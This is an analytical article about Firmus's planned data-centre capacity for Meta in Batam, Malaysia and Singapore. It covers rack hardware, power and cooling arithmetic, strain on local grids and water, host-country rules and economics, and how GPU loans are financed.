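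Investors took Meta's reported plan to sell excess AI capacity as bad news for its suppliers. CoreWeave's shares fell 10.8 per cent and Nebius's 12.4 per cent, according to The Standard's *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI capacity, Bloomberg News reports*. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that neoclouds relied on Meta for growth and that Meta might no longer need them. He compared Meta to SpaceX, whose AI business had rented out its Memphis data centre to Anthropic and Google. If Meta's own models were falling behind, it might have bought more computing than it could use.

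But Meta kept signing contracts. Its non-cancellable commitments rose by US$105 billion between the end of June and the end of September. Not all of that is for cloud capacity, but a company with too much computing would be very unlikely to commit to so much more spending. In late July Li said that Meta expected to continue having less computing than it could use profitably. On the same call Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta planned to enter the cloud business, but said it would be "foolish" to sell all of its computing for a short-term profit.

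Meta can be short of computing and still have some to sell because GPUs are not interchangeable. A team training a large model wants thousands of the newest chips in one building, with fast connections between them. Older chips scattered over several sites are little use for that, but they can still run smaller models for paying customers. Software written for Nvidia's chips may also need a lot of work before it runs well on Meta's own chips. So Meta could sensibly rent new Nvidia racks from Firmus while selling time on older machines.

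Timing can also leave a company with spare computing. Suppose a company needs 5 gigawatts in 2026 but owns only 3, so it rents 2 for five years. By 2028 it needs 8 gigawatts and has built another 5, so its own 8 cover everything and the rented 2 are spare. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because the company needed the rented computing for only two years but no supplier would build for a contract shorter than five.

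Meta wants to sell developers access to its models as well as surplus computing. It would need GPUs to answer their requests, so a successful service would increase its need for computing. Zuckerberg said he expected higher profit margins from selling "intelligence" than from selling raw computing, which suggests that he cares most about selling model access.

Meta's shortage of computing may be easing, however. In January Li spoke of capacity constraints, but in October Meta told investors that its present and planned capacity gave it flexibility to divide computing among training, its existing business and new products. It had not finished its capacity plans for 2027, the first year in which Firmus could deliver much in Southeast Asia. If Meta has too much capacity by then, it may want to sublet the Firmus machines. Neither company has said whether the contract allows that, and American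 export rules might limit who could rent them.

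## Where could Meta's machines stand, and what are they?

Firmus has or plans at least four sites in Southeast Asia that could hold Meta's machines. One is running in Singapore, one is under construction on the Indonesian island of Batam, and Firmus plans two more in Malaysia. Neither company has said which Meta will use.

| Site | Size | Building owner | Chips planned | Target date | Latest status |
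|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | About 4 MW | A landlord, unnamed | Already installed | Running | Operating |
| Batam, Indonesia | 360 MW | DayOne | Up to 170,000, probably GB300 first | First quarter of 2027 | Building under construction; Firmus still raising money for chips in late November |
| Malaysia, two sites | Undisclosed; at most about 420 MW together | Undisclosed | Vera Rubin NVL72 | By September 2028 | "Under development" |

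Firmus's two Malaysian sites could have at most about 420 megawatts between them. Sean gives about 865 megawatts for the company's five new sites, of which 84 are in the Tasmanian city of Launceston and 360 in Batam. The remainder is split between the two Malaysian sites and a fifth site whose location is unknown.

### Singapore

The Singapore site is almost certainly too small for what Meta wants. Its four megawatts would run about 25 GB300 racks, or 1,800 GPUs, a tenth of the number in Melbourne. Other customers presumably use much of that capacity already.

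Firmus leases the building. The landlord may be ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, a Singapore data centre company. It had invested in Firmus by June 2025, according to w.media's *AI infrastructure builder Firmus raises $280m in preparation for 2026 ASX listing* (2025), which also reported that Firmus planned sites in Thailand and India. Neither country was on Firmus's list 15 months later, so its other unbuilt sites call for some caution.

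Firmus could in theory add more capacity in Singapore. It has agreed with MPA, the country's port authority, to study seawater-cooled modular data centres on the waterfront, but it has not announced a site.

### Batam

Batam is an island just off Singapore. DayOne, a data centre developer based in Singapore, is constructing the buildings, and the campus is at Kabil Tech Park, according to BTW Media. Firmus will install chips in them that it expects to receive in 2027 and 2028. Tim Rosenfield of Firmus said in June 2026 that construction was under way and the campus would go live in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *AI start-up Firmus to build data centre in Batam with Nvidia*.

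DayOne has built at this scale before. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that a DayOne campus in the Malaysian state of Johor has 473 megawatts of IT power, more than Firmus plans for Batam. DayOne also runs an older campus on Batam, with about 72 megawatts. Epoch AI (2026) found that the third building there looked complete in satellite images from 19 March 2026, and judged that it was running by 17 April.

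The buildings at Kabil may even be early. On 29 September, the day Firmus announced the Meta agreement, Fary Djemy Francis of BP Batam, the island's development authority, said he hoped DayOne's data centre at Kabil would be running before the end of the year (Widodo, 2026, *Empat Data Center Kejar Operasi*). Francis did not mention Firmus, but Data Center Map, an industry directory, lists only one tenant at Kabil, "SMC Cloud Powered by firmus", so the first hall is probably for Firmus.

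DayOne has arranged the electricity too. Converge Digest reports a long-term agreement for 511 megavolt-amperes at Kabil, or about 450 megawatts of grid capacity.

The chips are less certain than the building. Firmus had planned to buy Batam's GPUs with money from its now-shelved IPO, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus shelves IPO, eyes private funding*. In late November it was still in talks about borrowing to buy GB300 chips for the site, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI company Firmus mulls US$1.5 billion bond offering after shelving IPO*. DayOne could therefore finish a hall before Firmus has chips to install in it.

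Melbourne gives some idea of how long the last stage, from handover to operation, takes. CDC expected to start handing over capacity there by April 2026, according to NZX, and Epoch AI estimates that the site began running in August. If DayOne hands over its first hall at the end of 2026 and the chips have already arrived, a similar four-month gap would put the first racks into service around April or May 2027, slightly later than Rosenfield's target.

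### Malaysia

Much less is public about the Malaysian sites. On 8 September 2026, Firmus announced a multi-year partnership under which OpenAI will take dedicated computing capacity at two of them. OpenAI is an anchor customer, meaning its commitment is large enough to help get the sites built. Firmus has not published the sites' sizes, the length or price of the contract, or OpenAI's share of the capacity.

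Firmus wrote that OpenAI "will contract" this capacity, which might mean that some of the detailed orders were still unsigned, but it included OpenAI in the 900 megawatts it described as contracted.

Sean places the Malaysian sites in Kuala Lumpur. If that is right, they are about 300 kilometres from DayOne's big campuses in Johor, and there is no sign that DayOne is the landlord. Firmus expects all five of its new sites to be ready within 24 months of the announcement, so a Malaysian site could open as late as September 2028 and still be on time.

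### Could Meta be in Batam or in Malaysia?

Either could hold a large block of machines for Meta, and the clues conflict.

Rosenfield's account of the Batam plan makes Batam a less likely site for Meta's machines. He told Bloomberg in June that Firmus's Australian projects were for hyperscalers, while Batam would be shared among "AI native" customers, younger companies whose whole business is AI. Nvidia supports the credit of such customers there, which Meta hardly needs. Firmus also said in June that it already had commitments worth US$25–30 billion for Batam. If those commitments filled the campus, Meta could be there only if it was one of those customers or if another customer dropped out.

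Malaysia seems less likely for a different reason. In the announcement that CNA reported, Firmus named Vera Rubin as OpenAI's chip but gave no chip generation for Meta. If Meta were getting the same new racks in the same buildings, Firmus would have had good reason to say so while it was trying to sell shares. The omission fits Batam a little better, since Firmus wants GB300 chips there. OpenAI may also have taken most of the Malaysian capacity.

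The odds are probably close to even, and Meta could also have space in both countries. The plural "facilities" in CNA's report fits that, although companies use the word loosely.

### Inside a GB300 rack

Meta's racks in Melbourne are GB300 NVL72s, and the first racks in Batam will probably be the same. Each GB300 is a module with two Blackwell Ultra GPUs and one 72-core general-purpose processor (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A rack holds 36 of these modules, so it has 72 GPUs. The match with the processor's 72 cores is a coincidence. The general-purpose processors prepare data and assign work to the GPUs, which do nearly all of the arithmetic.

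This makes "18,400 GB300 GPUs" slightly ambiguous, because it could mean 18,400 modules with 36,800 GPUs. But that many GPUs would fill 512 racks and draw at least 67 megawatts, and the Melbourne site has only about 42, so the figure must count individual GPUs. The 36,000 GB300 chips that SiliconANGLE reported were planned for Tasmania must also be individual GPUs. They would fill 500 racks and need 66–70 megawatts, which the 84-megawatt site could supply, while 36,000 modules would need twice as much.

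Nvidia links the 72 GPUs because a large model does not fit in the memory of one. A model with a trillion internal numbers takes up two terabytes, and a Blackwell Ultra GPU has about 0.29. Training takes far more, because for each number the machine also has to store how much to change it, a more precise copy, and two running averages of past changes. A common method uses 16 bytes per number, or 16 terabytes in total, which would fill at least 56 GPUs. A rack has about 20 terabytes of GPU memory, so the model fits with a little room to spare.

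Once engineers divide a model this way, the GPUs have to exchange data constantly. A model consists of layers, often a hundred or more, and each GPU may hold only a slice of every layer. It calculates its part of a layer, exchanges results with the others, and can start on the next layer only when the exchange is complete. If the connection is slow, expensive GPUs sit idle.

NVLink, Nvidia's connection inside the rack, carries about 0.9 terabytes per second in each direction for every GPU, compared with about 0.1 on the network between racks. Moving nine gigabytes therefore takes a hundredth of a second inside the rack and nearly a tenth between racks. Engineers try to keep the most frequent exchanges inside a rack and use the slower network for results that racks need to share only once per training step. A related link joins each processor to its two GPUs. Nvidia says this link is 25 times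 as energy-efficient as PCIe, the usual connection inside a computer.

A training run on thousands of GPUs still depends on the slower network, which is why the racks need to be close together.

### What Vera Rubin changes

Vera Rubin NVL72 keeps the same layout, with 72 of the new Rubin GPUs and 36 of the new Vera general-purpose processors in a rack. Nvidia has doubled the speed of NVLink and raised the speed at which each GPU reads its own memory from about 8 to about 22 terabytes per second. The faster memory helps most when a model is answering users, because the GPU has to read a large part of the model from memory for each piece of text it writes. For training, Nvidia advertises up to 3.5 times the speed of the first Blackwell GPUs, which is a best case, like its other comparisons.

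The new racks also use more electricity. According to trade reports, a Vera Rubin rack draws roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on its settings, while a GB300 rack draws 132 to 140. The power for 256 GB300 racks would therefore run only about 150 to 185 of the new ones. Each new rack also needs thicker power cables and more coolant, so a landlord who designed a hall for GB300 may have to refit it or leave some rack positions empty.

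Meta's choice of site may affect which chips it gets. If it takes early capacity in Batam, it will probably get GB300 racks, which would no longer be Nvidia's newest when they start running in 2027. In Malaysia, it would probably get Vera Rubin chips but wait longer. For a company training its largest models, a year's delay could easily cancel out the benefit of the better chip.

### What DSX specifies

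NVIDIA (2026) defines DSX, the platform for Meta's capacity, as covering a data centre's facilities, computing, networking and software, together with reference designs. These are detailed plans that a builder can copy or adapt. For an AI data centre, they must specify things such as how much power and coolant reach each row of racks and how the network cables run between them.

DSX also includes simulation tools that let a builder create a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the planned site, and test it before construction starts. According to Nvidia, the tools model the GPUs, the network and equipment from other suppliers. Testing the model could catch an expensive mistake, such as a row of racks that overheats when every GPU starts work at once. Schneider Electric, Siemens Energy and Vertiv are among the makers of power and cooling equipment that work with Nvidia on DSX.

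The DSX name doesn't show which generation of Nvidia hardware Meta will use, because Nvidia designed DSX for both Blackwell and Vera Rubin. DSX is also not exclusive to Firmus. Nvidia's announcement about Australia lists eight companies working with DSX, including Firmus's landlord, CDC, and its rival Sharon AI. With DSX, Meta should be able to count on Nvidia's racks fitting the hall and working properly in it, but a rival neocloud could offer the same assurance.

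### What HyperCube adds

HyperCube, the data hall that Firmus makes in sections, combines liquid cooling, mechanical equipment and electrical supply in a standard unit.

Coolant flows through metal plates that sit on the chips, warms up, and passes its heat to a second loop of liquid through a heat exchanger. The second loop carries the heat out of the building, where equipment releases it into the air. Liquid works better than air because water holds roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. Cooling a 140-kilowatt rack takes about 3.3 litres of water per second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius, or nearly 12 cubic metres of air per second with the same temperature rise.

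Firmus's contribution to HyperCube lies mostly in the equipment around the racks and in making it in a factory, since Nvidia's racks already come with plates and pipes for liquid cooling. The sections can be built while DayOne or another landlord finishes the building, and crews should get faster as they install more of them. Firmus expects this to save time and money, which is plausible, but the company has published no comparison with a similar conventionally built site and has never installed HyperCube at close to Batam's scale.

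In Melbourne, the last step of the cooling is conventional. The chillers that Epoch AI counted on the roof of CDC's building are air-cooled, with 20 fans each. A chiller is a large refrigeration unit whose compressors can use a lot of power, so the power needed for cooling depends on the landlord's equipment and the weather as well as on HyperCube.

Work on Firmus's projects continued after its share sale failed in October. Maas Group, an Australian contractor that owns 3.2 per cent of Firmus, said its A$1.1 billion of orders were still in place and it had received A$373 million for them, according to Ekonomim's *Firmus ASX halka arzından çekildi*. The report does not break the work down by site, so it is only weak evidence of progress in Southeast Asia.

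### How efficient are Firmus's data centres?

Few measurements support Firmus's promise of a PUE (total power divided by IT load) of at most 1.1. Firmus recorded 1.03 in Tasmania in 2021, but that installation was far smaller and in a cool climate, so the result is a poor guide to what the 360-megawatt Batam campus will achieve near the equator.

A better comparison is DC Tuas, a liquid-cooled data centre in Singapore. JTC, the government's industrial land agency, gives it a figure of 1.25 and calls it the most efficient data centre in the region among those shared by several customers. The building opened recently, so 1.25 may be a design value rather than a year's measured average. Epoch AI puts the total power of the AI data centres it tracks at 20 to 50 per cent above their IT power, a figure of 1.2–1.5.

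Firmus could still beat those figures. DC Tuas has to suit many kinds of equipment, some of which needs cold air, while Firmus can design each hall for one type of rack. The newest racks also tolerate fairly warm coolant. If the liquid leaving the building is much hotter than the tropical air, fans alone can cool it and the compressors can stay off for most of the year. A figure of 1.1 in Batam is physically possible and would be very good, but it remains a target until a large site has run for a year.

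The difference would matter to customers. If Batam's 360 megawatts are the total for the site, a figure of 1.1 leaves 327 megawatts for computers, and 1.25 leaves 288. At Melbourne's ratio of power to GPUs, the 39-megawatt gap would power about 17,600 GPUs, nearly as many as at Melbourne itself.

Power usage effectiveness also leaves out how much useful work the computers do. A hall full of idle GPUs can have an excellent figure.

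### How many GPUs fit in a megawatt?

The three published power figures for Melbourne are fairly close. NZX gave CDC's allocation as about 40 megawatts, Epoch AI estimates 41 of IT power, and Sean reports 42. That is 2.2 to 2.3 kilowatts for each of the roughly 18,400 GPUs Firmus announced. The racks need only 1.8 to 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, and other equipment or spare capacity accounts for the rest.

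These three figures are not independent measurements. Epoch AI combines satellite images with company statements, then estimates power with a model, according to its *Methodology*. For Melbourne, it reported the capacity Firmus had disclosed. The 41 megawatts may therefore be little more than the GPU count multiplied by a standard power allowance per GPU. A meter reading would probably be lower still, since AI data centres draw on average only 60–80 per cent of their capacity.

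For Batam, 360 megawatts divided by 170,000 accelerators gives 2.1 kilowatts each, which is close to the figure for Melbourne. If all the accelerators were GB300 GPUs, they would fill about 2,360 racks, which draw 312 to 331 megawatts. If 360 megawatts is the total for the site, that would leave only 29 to 48 megawatts for cooling, network and storage. This might be barely enough at Firmus's promised efficiency, but not at a power usage effectiveness of 1.25.

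The 360 megawatts seems more likely to be the IT load. The whole campus would then need 396 megawatts at Firmus's figure of 1.1, or 450 at 1.25, and 450 is exactly what DayOne has secured from the grid. The match could be a coincidence, because DayOne may have kept 90 of those megawatts for other tenants.

Neither reading leaves enough power for 170,000 Rubin GPUs, whose racks alone would draw about 450 to 540 megawatts. Either most of the chips will be GB300s or the campus will have fewer than 170,000. Firmus did say "up to" 170,000. Its June announcement also listed "Vera" separately from "Vera Rubin", and Vera alone is a general-purpose processor, so Firmus may have counted some chips that are not GPUs.

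The same arithmetic gives a sense of what Meta might get from a contract. Nobody has published Meta's figure, so the table uses a block of 100 megawatts, a round number.

| What 100 megawatts covers | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, IT load only | About 620 | About 45,000 |
| GB300, whole site at a PUE of 1.1 | About 570 | About 41,000 |
| GB300, whole site at a PUE of 1.25 | About 500 | About 36,000 |
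| Vera Rubin, IT load only | About 370–450 | About 27,000–32,000 |

The GB300 rows use Epoch AI's estimate for Melbourne of about 160 kilowatts of IT power per rack, including each rack's share of the other equipment. The Vera Rubin row adds the same proportion for other equipment to the reported power of the new racks.

By Epoch AI's conversion, 45,000 GB300 GPUs would do the work of about 112,000 H100s, from the older Hopper generation. The Vera Rubin block would contain about a third fewer GPUs, but if each trained models even twice as fast as a GB300, Meta would get 20 to 40 per cent more computing from the same electricity.

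## What do the data centres bring to the host countries, and what do they cost them?

Firmus's plans would strain Batam more than Malaysia or Singapore, because Batam's power grid is small and shared with the neighbouring island of Bintan. In October 2026 the local state-owned utility, PLN Batam, could supply about 930 megawatts, and its customers were using about 780 (Widodo, *PLN Batam Bantah Blackout Dipicu Tes Data Center*, 2026). How much of that supply the Firmus campus would use depends on what its 360-megawatt figure measures and how heavily its machines are used.

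| Assumption | Power from the grid | Share of Batam's supply |
|---|---|---|
| 360 MW is the whole site | 360 MW | 39% |
| 360 MW is the IT load, at a PUE of 1.1 | 396 MW | 43% |
| The same site at typical use, 60–80% of capacity | 240–320 MW | 26–34% |
| DayOne's full grid contract at Kabil | 450 MW | 48% |

Even the lowest of these figures is well above the 150 megawatts that PLN Batam has to spare.

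### Can Batam supply the electricity?

PLN Batam wants 1,200–1,300 megawatts of supply capacity by the end of 2027. In July it signed a contract for 300 megawatts from two gas-fired plants, according to RRI's *Batam Secures 300 MW Power Boost to Support Industrial Growth* (2026). The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that a new pipeline will bring more gas from the West Natuna fields. The utility also burns coal at its Tanjung Kasam plant and was seeking new supplies for it in February, according to Gurky's *PLN Batam launches open tender for medium-term coal supply* (2026). It also plans solar plants and batteries, but a campus that opens in 2027 will presumably run mostly on gas and coal.

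The extra 270–370 megawatts would roughly cover the campus at typical use if nobody else needed more. But PLN Batam says demand is growing by more than 15 per cent, which would add almost 120 megawatts in a year. *PLN Batam Siapkan Tambahan Listrik 2.070 MW* (Alfian, 2026) also lists connections for other data centres, all at the contract stage: two of 511 megavolt-amperes for DayOne and two of 305 for a company called EGS. If the second connection in each pair is a backup, the two companies could draw about 720 megawatts, nearly as much as the grid's total load in October.

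PLN Batam does not seem to expect the data centres to use that much power soon. It forecasts that its load will grow by only 300–400 megawatts between 2027 and 2032, less than DayOne's Kabil contract alone, though the forecast may leave out some data centres. Its president director, Kwin Fo, said the new data centres would start at no more than 10 per cent of their capacity, which for Kabil would be about 45 megawatts. The present reserve could supply that, but not a quick expansion to the full 360 megawatts.

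On 12 October the power failed across both islands, and a rumour spread that a data centre test had caused it. Kwin Fo denied this. The denial is plausible, because a month later Batam's data centres were drawing less than 50 megawatts in total (Tahang, *PLN Batam Ungkap Pasokan Listrik Data Center Masih Minim*, 2026).

### Electricity in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's grid is much larger. Firmus's two planned sites there would use at most about 420 megawatts, or 2 per cent of Peninsular Malaysia's peak demand. The difficulty is that many other companies have similar plans. Malaysian data centres used 405 megawatts in 2024 and 710 in 2025, according to CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027*. By August 2026 they were using 1,374 megawatts and had signed contracts for 2,346, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟定数据中心自行供应水电条例*.

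Official forecasts of data centres' electricity demand in Malaysia are inconsistent. In October 2026 the government, citing the energy ministry, projected that it could reach 12.9 gigawatts by 2030. In November the same ministry expected data centres to account for 21 per cent of the country's electricity demand in 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. That is about 10.5 gigawatts, which is less than the October projection for 2030. The October figure may be based on the power developers have requested, and the November figure on the power they are expected to use. Data centres were using only 59 per cent of their contracted power in August, so the lower forecast looks more realistic.

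Coal and gas produce 81 per cent of Malaysia's electricity, according to Sunway University's *Data Centres In Malaysia*. *Data Centre Electricity Demand In Malaysia Projected To Surge To 31%* reports that, to meet the new demand, the government is keeping old coal and gas plants open longer and inviting bids to build more gas capacity. The government also requires data centres to get at least 30 per cent of their energy from renewable sources. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, warned in July that reliance on fossil fuels could make Malaysia's 2050 net-zero target harder to reach, according to Malay Mail's *OECD says Malaysia’s data centre boom brings growth but few jobs* (2026).

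Malaysia's national utility, TNB, is spending RM43 billion (about US$11 billion) on its grid and has cut the wait for a connection from up to three years to as little as 12 months, according to The Rakyat Post's *Malaysia Is Spending RM43 Billion To Keep The Lights On* (2026). Other customers will benefit from some of this work. But if data centres reserve power and don't use it, someone still has to pay for the lines and power stations. Malaysia therefore plans to bill operators for all the capacity they reserve, as in a take-or-pay contract. It is also considering charging large users higher prices to protect households.

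Singapore has much less room for new sites. It generates nearly all its electricity from natural gas, and it paused approvals of large data centres from 2019 to 2022. It now approves those that meet its sustainability requirements, but the current rules suit small operators better than hyperscalers, according to AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026). AMRO, a Singapore-based organisation that monitors the region's economies, says the pause pushed investment into the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. Firmus's four megawatts in Singapore are too little to matter much to the country's power or water supply.

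### How much water would a Firmus site need?

How much water a data centre uses depends mostly on how it removes heat. Many data centres evaporate water in cooling towers. Evaporating a litre removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a site that removes all its heat this way needs at least 1.5 litres for every kilowatt-hour its computers use. AMRO's figure is 4.2 million litres a day per 100 megawatts, or 1.75 litres per kilowatt-hour. Johor allows up to 1.8, the same as Singapore, according to Malay Mail's *How Johor vets data centres* (2026).

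At AMRO's rate, a 360-megawatt campus would need about 15 million litres of water a day, roughly the amount 36,000 people use. Firmus should need much less because its data centres pipe liquid directly to the chips. Johor's public works chairman, Mohamad Fazli Mohamad Salleh, says data centres cooled this way use 0.05–0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, which would be 0.4–1.7 million litres a day for the same campus.

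But liquid cooling does not guarantee such a low figure. If DayOne installs cooling towers at Kabil, water use could be close to Johor's limit. If it installs air-cooled chillers like those on the Melbourne building, the campus will need very little water but more electricity. Batam has limited clean water and power infrastructure, yet it had attracted at least 16 new data centres by August 2026, as Fadli reported in *Batam data center expansion threatens water, electricity supplies* (2026).

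Governments can limit how much water data centres use, as Johor has done. Its 19 operating data centres asked for 73 million litres a day and the state approved 21 million, about 1 per cent of its treated water, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor’s treated water output*. Some Johor sites also use recycled sewage water. But Firmus's Malaysian sites may be around Kuala Lumpur, where other authorities control the supply. A member of parliament from neighbouring Selangor said that even housing projects there had struggled to get enough water, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*. The federal trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has warned states against overcommitting water to data centres, but said he could not stop a state that insists it has enough.

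### What do the governments require?

A national task force must approve each new data centre in Malaysia, taking into account its power and water use and its expected contribution to the economy. Approved projects must have at least 30 per cent local content, and the investment agency checks this every six months, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026). Firmus could struggle to meet this requirement if the agency counts the chips, which are imported and make up most of the cost of an AI data centre. Firmus also makes its cooling and electrical modules in Australia, so it would import equipment that another developer might buy locally.

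Indonesia's rules are more fragmented. AMRO says that investors have to deal with several agencies instead of one, and that delays in getting tax exemptions discourage some of them. Firmus avoids part of this by leasing from DayOne.

On 12 November 2026, a week before the American chip licence rule took effect, Johari announced that Malaysia would legally require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He said some companies had rented space in Malaysia, imported GPUs and then sent them to other countries. The government expects to bring a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, and the GPU disclosure requirement will cover only GPUs subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new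 US rule* (2026). Those would almost certainly include Firmus's Vera Rubin chips.

"We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Malaysia's parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Power figures would help officials catch only large discrepancies. A hall with 45,000 GB300 GPUs can draw about 100 megawatts, so a reading of 20 megawatts would suggest that many of the chips were switched off or gone. But normal power use varies so much that 4,500 GPUs could easily disappear unnoticed. Officials would need serial numbers and inspections to detect a loss of that size.

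### Investment, tax and jobs

Malaysia has approved RM385.7 billion (about US$96 billion) of data centre investment since 2021, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia tightens scrutiny of data centres* (2026). Foreign investors account for about 70 per cent of it. The approved money has not necessarily been spent, and only 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating in November 2026. Construction contracts, a better measure of what local companies have gained, reached a record RM18.2 billion in 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).

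AMRO estimates that about 30 per cent of the value from building a data centre stays in Malaysia, while about 70 per cent of the value from its running costs, mainly rent and electricity, does. The share from building is probably lower for an AI data centre, because expensive imported chips make up more of the building cost.

The government also gives up some tax to attract these projects. A new operator can qualify for either a reduced tax rate or an allowance that lets it deduct 60 or 100 per cent of its capital spending from its taxable income. At Malaysia's standard company rate of 24 per cent, a 60 per cent allowance on RM1 billion of spending saves RM144 million in tax. The opposition party PSM, in Links' *Malaysia's data centre boom*, has asked the government to publish what it gains after subtracting such incentives and the cost of public infrastructure. Without that figure, it is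 hard to say whether the government gains or loses money overall.

Data centres create few permanent jobs. AMRO puts the average at 30–50 per data centre once it is running. The 27 projects that the task force had approved by July 2026 should create 4,053 jobs for RM226 billion of investment, or one for every RM56 million (US$14 million). Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, credited the 143 projects approved between 2021 and June 2025 with 1,429 jobs for RM144.4 billion, or one for every RM101 million.

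If building in Batam costs as much per megawatt as in Melbourne, the campus would cost about US$14 billion. Based on the two Malaysian ratios, it would have roughly 550 to 1,000 jobs, while AMRO's average suggests far fewer. A few hundred seems a reasonable guess. Construction employs many more people, but only until the buildings are finished.

### Is Asia-Pacific becoming "a producer of intelligence"?

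When Firmus announced its contract with OpenAI in September, Tim Rosenfield said the deal made Asia-Pacific "a producer of intelligence, not just a consumer of it", according to Pulse 2.0's *Firmus Surpasses 900 MW Contracted Capacity With OpenAI Partnership And Malaysia Expansion*. TNW objected that Malaysia was supplying land, power and a grid connection for American chips and an American customer. It argued that the economic gain was real, but that Malaysia had only taken a new position in somebody else's supply chain.

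The same objection applies to Meta. Firmus will own the chips, and Meta will decide what they compute. A model that Meta trains in Batam or Malaysia will belong to Meta, which can copy it and run it anywhere. The host country will have no special right to use it. If Meta rents a whole block, local companies can't use those machines either.

Most of the money from the Batam campus would leave Indonesia. Firmus's forecast implies rent of US$4.2–5 billion a year. At typical use, the campus would consume 2.1–2.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If electricity costs 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the utility PLN Batam would receive US$170–220 million, or 3 to 5 per cent of the rent, and would have to spend part of that on fuel. Wages, local contractors and taxes would add something. Much of the rest would pay for Nvidia's chips, interest on loans, and the building, whose owner, DayOne, is based in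 Singapore. Any profit would go to Firmus's shareholders, who include Nvidia, Blackstone funds and other American investors.

There is still a good case for Rosenfield's claim. Countries normally count production where it happens, whoever owns the equipment. Malaysia's exports include chips that foreign companies assemble in Penang, and few people would deny that Malaysia produces them. In The Rakyat Post's *Malaysia Has Land, Power And Data Centres. Now Let's Make Money* (2026), Wong Weng Yew, who runs the Malaysian operator Open DC, similarly describes computing as a digital export made from local electricity. According to The Star's *Bank Negara cautiously optimistic on FDI inflow into Malaysian in 2026* (2025), the central bank's governor said in November 2025 that data centres had started to contribute to services exports. The region also includes Australia, where Firmus makes its HyperCube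 modules.

A chip factory employs thousands of people, some of whom learn enough to start suppliers or competitors. A data centre with a few hundred staff offers far fewer jobs and much less opportunity to learn the business. Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, the chairman of Malaysia's investment agency, compares data centres to a highway, whose benefits are mostly indirect (The Star, *Data centres generate wider indirect economic spillover benefits*, 2026). The comparison works best when local companies can use the computing, just as anyone can drive on a highway. But Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that the hyperscalers there are mostly Western and use the capacity mainly for themselves (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

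"A producer of computing" would therefore be more accurate for a block that Meta or OpenAI rents. Rosenfield's phrase would fit Batam better if the younger AI companies he wants as customers there included some from Indonesia or its neighbours, because they would own the models they trained and keep more of the profit in the region. Firmus has not named any. In September it said it planned a programme to give researchers and organisations access to AI, but for Australia.

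## How does Firmus pay for chips before Meta pays Firmus?

Firmus pays the deposit on its chips with shareholders' money and borrows most of the rest. It repays the loans from the rent once the chips are running. Lenders accept this because customers like Meta have promised to pay that rent. The method seems to have worked in Melbourne. In Batam, Firmus has ordered the chips but was still looking for the loan in late November 2026.

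| Step | Melbourne | Batam |
|---|---|---|
| Customer signs a contract | Announced in March 2026 | Commitments announced in June 2026 |
| Firmus orders chips and pays a deposit | Done | US$8.3 billion ordered; up to US$550 million of prepayments due by December |
| Lenders pay for most of the chips | Probably the US$1.2 billion Blackstone-led loan | Still in talks in late November |
| Firmus installs the chips | Running since about August | Building under construction |
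| Customer starts paying rent | Probably since about August | 2027 at the earliest |
| Firmus repays the loan from the rent | Presumably started | Not started |

Meta's new machines in Southeast Asia have to go through the same steps, wherever they stand.

### Who goes first?

*How to price a gpu loan*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how a new neocloud can get stuck because each party wants the others to commit first. Lenders want a customer's contract, or a hyperscaler with a good credit rating that will pay if the customer doesn't. The customer wants proof that the neocloud can put down deposits on the equipment. Shareholders have to provide those deposits, but they want to know that there is a customer and a lender. Landlords are just as cautious about leasing out a data hall.

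A young company in this position usually raises the money from investors. Firmus raised about US$933 million from share sales between September 2025 and May 2026, according to HeadTopics. More than half of that seems to have come from a US$505 million sale in April, which the investment firm Coatue led and Nvidia joined. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Data Center Builder Firmus Raises $505 Million* (2026) gave a higher total of US$1.35 billion in six months, which may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid, or money that was not for shares.

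In August Firmus raised another US$2 billion from investors including Nvidia, Blackstone and Coatue. The Business Times calls this sum "commitments", so Firmus may not have received all of it. With the full amount, Firmus could easily pay US$550 million in deposits for Batam.

Firmus's Melbourne site shows how rent could cover loan repayments. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost about US$1.6 billion, and Firmus has borrowed about US$1.2 billion from a group of lenders led by Blackstone, an American investment firm. If the whole loan went into Melbourne, it covered three-quarters of the cost, and shareholders paid the other US$400 million. Repaying the loan in equal instalments over five years, at 9 per cent interest, would take about US$310 million a year. At the rent Firmus expects in Batam, Melbourne would bring in US$490–570 million a year, leaving US$180–260 million for electricity,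 the lease on the hall, staff and profit. The five-year term and the use of the whole loan in Melbourne are assumptions.

### Why is Meta's signature worth a loan?

The contract lets a lender to Firmus rely on Meta, whose operations brought in enough cash in less than two days, on average, during the third quarter of 2026 to cover a year's rent at Melbourne. Without it, the lender would have to rely on Firmus, which has yearly revenue of US$51 million, and on chips that lose value every year. Interest on the Blackstone-led loan alone is about twice that revenue.

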